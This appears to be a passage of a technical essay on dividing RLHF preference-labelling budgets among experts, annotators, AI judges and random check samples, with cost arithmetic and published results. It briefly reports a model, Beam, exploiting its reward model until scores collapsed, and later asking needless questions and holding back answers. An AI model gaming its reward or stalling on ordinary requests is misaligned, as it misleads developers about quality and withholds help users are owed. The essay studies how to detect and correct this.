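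This kind of gate is hard to run in a fast loop. Experts can't spend days testing a version that is replaced after five hours, so most of the checks have to be automatic. Small declines can also accumulate. If a gate tolerates a drop of 0.2 points and four new versions pass it each day, a score can fall 5.6 points in a week without any version failing. Comparing each version with a fixed one from several weeks earlier, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would reveal the decline. Experts could still examine one version a week in depth. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that these experts should read responses from the product's own conversations, including those with its most dependent users, because the general benchmarks missed behaviour that appeared only in such conversations.

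## Dividing a labelling budget among people, AI judges and random checks

After choosing a comparison, a developer can have an expert label it for about $47, an ordinary annotator for about $1.30, or a judge model for about one cent, at the prices used so far. The developer can also decide that the comparison doesn't need a label, which costs nothing.

### Four options for each comparison

| Option | Where it fits | Example |
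|---|---|---|
| Expert | Being right takes knowledge that annotators and judge models may both lack | Two proofs, one with a subtle gap |
| Ordinary annotator | The judge is unreliable or untested, and an attentive reader can tell which response is better | Two condolence letters |
| Judge model | The judge has matched people's choices on similar comparisons | A refusal and a compliant answer to a hacking request |
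| No label | Any answer would change little | Two nearly identical responses |

Human labels aren't always more accurate than an AI judge's. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5% of arithmetic problems and hurried annotators are wrong on 10%. Replacing 100 of the judge's labels with human ones would cost $129 more and double the errors from 5 to 10. If the judge is wrong about tone 35% of the time and annotators 20%, the same $129 would remove 15 errors, at $8.60 each. The developer therefore needs to know the judge's error rate for each kind of prompt, not just overall.

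Unlabelled comparisons can still be used in training. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* trains a small classifier on a few labels and uses it to label the other comparisons. Human evaluators compared the resulting models with ones trained on 100 times as many original labels. The models trained on the classifier's labels won 76.2% of the time with IPO, a relative of DPO, but did worse than the others with DPO itself.

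### Sending a judge's likely mistakes to people

In 2024, Miranda and colleagues proposed predicting how good a reward model each mix of human and AI labels would produce, then using the best mix. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, instead look for the AI's mistakes:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. The researchers rank the comparisons by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice.
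3. They reverse the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and have people label the doubtful comparisons next to them in the ranking.
4. The next reward model trains on several copies of each human label, plus the AI labels that the previous model supported well.
5. After a few rounds, the latest reward model labels the whole dataset.

With human labels for 6% of Anthropic's dialogue data, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, up from GPT-4o's 74.7%. With human labels for 7% of a summarization dataset, it reached 88.0%, up from 78.8%. The researchers then trained policies with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the policies' responses with the starting model's.

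| Training labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| *RLTHF* | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The random version used as many human labels as the targeted one but didn't get the same cleaning and relabelling, so the table doesn't show how random and targeted human labels compare in otherwise identical pipelines. A separate test suggests that the cleaning and relabelling matter a lot. After five rounds on the dialogue data, accuracy was 75.7% without human labels and barely higher, at 75.8%, with targeted human labels alone. With copying and strict filtering as well, it was 87.7%.

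The human labels came from existing datasets. The 89.6% accuracy is also surprisingly high for Anthropic's data, on which Bai and colleagues' preference model reached 67% to 74%. The test labels may therefore have been cleaner than raw human ones.

Similar routing works between two AI models. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a fast reward model for most comparisons and a slower reasoning model as the judge for those with high epistemic uncertainty. They don't send a comparison to the judge just because it is close, since a stronger judge can't settle a question on which people differ. Routing by uncertainty improved accuracy more than sending the judge the same number of randomly chosen comparisons.

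A judge can also give the same response different scores on different calls. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) divides a limited budget of repeated calls according to how much the scores vary. Averaging more calls reduces this randomness, but it won't correct a judge that consistently favours long answers.

### How much care a human label needs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines a small set of human-checked labels with many more from AI models. When the reward model gets a human-checked comparison wrong, the pipeline retrieves up to eight similar ones from a large pool. When the reward model gets it right, the limit is 8(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability it gave the correct answer. The pipeline therefore retrieves at most four comparisons when p is 0.6 and at most one when p is 0.9. AI models label the retrieved comparisons, guided by similar examples that people have already checked.

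In a test of one round, filtering new data with AI models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI models human-checked examples added 0.9 points over ordinary AI labelling.

The annotators' instructions and tools also affected the score. When annotators had only the conversation and the two responses, it rose from 71.0 to 71.4, which could be noise because the three batches of data had differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. Notes on what a good answer needed brought it to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search engines, AI assistants and code execution, brought it to 74.2. Anyone who budgets for quick and researched human opinions as if they were the same will misjudge both their cost and their value.

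The strict instructions have a drawback, which the paper acknowledges: they make labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences.

### Which annotator to ask

Liu and colleagues describe a common way to represent differences between annotators. It adds a reliability parameter β to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the better response wins with probability

p = sigmoid(β × reward gap).

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024), each annotator's β also depends on the subject. The method applies the D-optimal rule to every combination of comparison and annotator, and the information in a label becomes β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where z is again the difference in features.

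They prove that the most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. With a reward gap of 0.5, β²p(1 − p) is 0.24 for an annotator whose β is 1 and 0.79 for an expert whose β is 2. With a gap of 2, it is 0.10 for the annotator and 0.07 for the expert, who picks the better response 98% of the time and would pick it only slightly more often if the gap were larger. The annotator's occasional mistakes then provide more information about the size of the gap. But a developer who only needs to know which response is better is still better off asking the expert.

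The researchers tested the method on PRISM with 14 groups of annotators, 22 topics and a budget of 5,000 labels. They evaluated each reward model by using it to choose among existing responses, then averaging the scores people had given the chosen ones. With batches of 50, using the method to choose both the comparison and the annotator gave 69.7, against 68.7 for choosing both at random. Using it to choose only the annotator gave 69.3, and using it to choose only the comparison gave 68.4, which was worse than random. With batches of 100, using it for both beat random selection by 0.5 points, but using it for either one alone was worse than random. The method needs roughly 300 reliability estimates before it can start.

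A developer may also care whose preferences the AI labels get wrong. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, have a small model predict each person's choices, and estimate its errors from the predictions of three larger models. If the small model gives response 1 a 0.9 chance and the larger ones average 0.3, the expected squared error is

0.3 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57.

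If both give 0.9, it is only 0.09. The method multiplies the expected improvement by a weight that is larger for people whom the AI labels represent badly. In one setting, a label for someone whose AI labels score 0.7 out of 1 counts about 2.5 times as much as one for someone at 0.9.

In a test where profiles with synthetic preferences stood in for people, collecting the profiles' labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on all the true labels. The gap is in how well the policies predicted the profiles' preferences. The rule for choosing which comparisons to label gives a comparison an expected error of 0.25 when every model predicts 50%, so it can use labels on comparisons where preferences are almost evenly split.

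### Beam's judge and its fortnightly check

Reflection used human labels mainly to keep an AI judge accurate when it trained Beam, an open-weight model, to hold helpful conversations (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The judge compared each of Beam's answers with a fixed answer from another model and gave one of five verdicts, which became the reward.

Every two weeks, annotators rated responses from the latest versions of Beam and rival models on 200 to 300 prompts. Five people judged each pair, and Reflection averaged the three ratings that agreed most, which can make a three-to-two split look unanimous. At one pair per prompt and $1.30 per label, 250 prompts would cost about $1,600, though rating nine qualities for each response probably costs more.

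The regular labels showed that annotators' preferences changed as the model improved. At first, they depended most on whether a response covered everything. Later, staying focused mattered more, so a judge calibrated only once could have kept rewarding extra material.

Under the first training recipe, Beam's scores still peaked early and then collapsed as it exploited the reward model. Reflection switched to stronger judges and better comparison answers, and penalised length because the reward model favoured longer responses.

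Beam also began asking needless questions, much as Cursor's Composer had. Some of its training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the behaviour spread to ordinary conversations. Reflection added two automatic checks, which penalised unnecessary content and holding back an answer. It set each penalty according to how often human labels confirmed what the check had flagged, and the needless questions became less common.

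The offline judge predicted that Beam would beat a rival model, GLM-5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. The close match is reassuring, but it covers only one pair of models.

### Complaints as directions for annotators

Developers can use complaints and other production signals to choose which responses annotators judge, without using the signals as labels. Suppose users complain about 1,000 responses and 400 of the complaints are mistaken. Training on the complaints directly would add 400 wrong labels. Having annotators judge those cases would cost $520 and still produce usable labels.

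A team could adapt the Skywork pipeline's search for this purpose. The team would first remove conversations it has no permission to use, then group the complaints by subject and retrieve similar prompts that drew no complaint. The current policy would write two new responses to each prompt in both sets, and annotators would compare them without knowing how the original user reacted. If annotators find the same fault in both sets, it is probably widespread. If they find it in neither, the complaint may have been mistaken or the policy may have improved.

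This search can't find failures that users don't notice. For example, in the customer-service tasks in Kongsilp's experiment, customers thanked agents who had failed. Finding such failures requires some comparisons chosen without regard to anyone's reaction.

### When selection pays for itself

Let c be the price of a label, s the added cost of selecting each one, and g the number of random labels that do the work of one selected label. Buying n selected labels costs n(c + s), and matching them with random labels costs gnc. Selection therefore pays when

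s < (g − 1)c.

| Price of a label | Most that selection can add per label, g = 1.1 | Most that selection can add per label, g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, $0.01 | $0.001 | $0.04 |
| Annotator, $1.30 | $0.13 | $5.20 |
| Expert, $47 | $4.70 | $188 |

The added cost includes computing, engineering and any extra time annotators spend on harder comparisons. If $20,000 of engineering supports a single purchase of 10,000 labels, it adds $2 to each label, which is fine at g = 5 but far too much at g = 1.1. If selected comparisons take twice as long to label, s is at least c, so g has to exceed 2. The computing overhead measured for active DPO was small compared with the price of human labels, but g was often 1 or less in those experiments, and no overhead is worth paying when g is that low.

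g also depends on the goal. Melikidze and colleagues' results imply a g of about 6 for training a policy with DPO and 1.5 for training a reward model. For a team that hasn't measured g on its own data, a published figure is a guess.

### Three votes or three new comparisons

Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

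0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

With 3,000 labels, a developer could therefore label 1,000 comparisons three times each and get about 784 right, or label 3,000 comparisons once each and get about 2,100 right. The second set has a higher error rate, 30% instead of 21.6%, but it covers three times as many situations, and random errors partly cancel out in training. For training data, labelling new comparisons is usually better. Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, where each error distorts the measurement, or when good comparisons are scarce.

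Asking for a third vote only when the first two disagree gives the same majority as always collecting three. Two annotators disagree 42% of the time in this example, so the average falls from 3 labels per comparison to 2.42.

Majority votes help much less when annotators make the same mistakes. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of nine is right 90% of the time and costs $11.70, compared with $47 for an expert. But if nine out of ten annotators miss a wrong date, a single label is right 10% of the time and a majority of three only 2.8% of the time, so the expert is worth the extra money.

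Some comparisons have no right answer to vote on. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers labelled each comparison. After very long texts were removed, 26% of the labels were ties.

### How selection distorts the data

Suppose a pool has 8,000 easy comparisons, on which the reward model is right 90% of the time, and 2,000 hard ones, on which it is right 60% of the time. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 84%. If a selection rule labels 400 easy comparisons and 1,600 hard ones, accuracy on the labelled set is 66%. As the reward model improves, the rule may select harder comparisons, so accuracy on the labelled set can fall while the model gets better.

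Uncertainty-based selection also skips the reward model's confident mistakes, and because nobody labels them, the measured accuracy doesn't reveal these blind spots.

The dataset also reflects the weaknesses of the model used to select it. If that model was uncertain about tax deductions, the dataset may contain hundreds of comparisons about them. The next model may already answer tax questions well but do poorly on medical questions, which the old model answered well. Labels selected for one model may therefore be less useful for training its successor than a random set of the same size.

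Importance weighting can correct the accuracy figure if the developer knows each comparison's chance of selection. In the example, a hard comparison had an 80% chance and an easy one 5%. Each label counts as 1 divided by that chance, so hard ones count 1.25 times and easy ones 20 times:

(960 × 1.25 + 360 × 20) / 10,000 = 84%,

where 960 and 360 are the correct predictions in each group. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) builds this into data collection by giving every candidate a calculated chance of receiving a human label and then drawing at random. A rule that always takes the top 64 can't use the correction, because everything else had no chance of selection.

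The weighted figure is also less precise, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points here, against 0.8 for 2,000 labels chosen at random. The developer can also use the same weights in the training loss, but then one careless label on an easy comparison counts 20 times, and the weighting undoes much of the emphasis on harder comparisons.

The developer draws a random check sample from recent prompts before the selection rule runs, has people label it, and keeps it out of training to use as a test. The sample measures the reward model's accuracy and the AI judge's agreement with people, and it can reveal problems that no selection rule was designed to find. If 1% of prompts trigger a certain fault, 500 random comparisons will include about five such prompts on average, and the chance of including none is less than 1%. The annotators still have to recognise the fault, so some of the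 sample should go to experts.

### One round of 10,000 labels

Suppose a team has 50,000 candidate comparisons for a labelling round and knows from the previous round's check sample where its AI judge agrees with people.

| Purpose | Who labels | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine comparisons | Judge | 5,000 | $50 |
| Most uncertain comparisons | Annotators | 2,000 | $2,600 |
| Random comparisons for training | Annotators | 1,000 | $1,300 |
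| Prompts found through complaints | Annotators | 800 | $1,040 |
| Random check sample | Annotators | 700 | $910 |
| Repeated labels on the check sample | Annotators | 400 | $520 |
| Specialist and disputed comparisons | Experts | 100 | $4,700 |
| Total | | 10,000 | $11,120 |

The judge labels half of the comparisons because its labels cost almost nothing and a policy can still learn from easy comparisons. It labels only the kinds of prompt on which it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The team records the source of each label so that it can remove the judge's labels if a fault turns up later.

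The largest share of human labels, 2,000, goes to uncertain comparisons because they should teach the reward model most. The team picks these with a rule that avoids near-duplicates. The 1,000 random training labels provide a baseline for judging that rule and keep ordinary requests in the data. The team uses complaints to choose 800 comparisons, half with prompts that drew a complaint and half with similar prompts that didn't.

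With 700 check comparisons, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Two more people label 200 of them, chosen at random, to show how often annotators agree. The experts receive 42% of the money for 1% of the labels, so the team sends them only 100 comparisons. Of these, 80 need specialist knowledge or are ones on which the judge and the reward model strongly disagree. The other 20 are random factual comparisons on which everyone else seems confident. The team leaves the remaining 40,400 comparisons unlabelled.

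Suppose selection adds about 33 cents to the cost of each label, so that it breaks even at a g of about 1.25. To decide whether to keep selecting, the team trains one reward model on 800 of the uncertain comparisons, drawn at random, and another on the 1,000 random ones. It adds the same older data to both training sets and tests both models on the check sample. If the model trained on the 800 does at least as well as the other, selection is worth its added cost.

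One round is too noisy to decide this. If the two reward models disagree on 10% of the check comparisons, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 1.2 points, which falls to 0.7 over three rounds. The team stops selecting and spends the money on random comparisons instead when the 800 have done worse than the 1,000 over three rounds combined. It pauses sooner if accuracy on the check sample clearly drops while accuracy on the selected comparisons rises. A team that trains with DPO should run the same test on two policies and have people compare the policies' responses.
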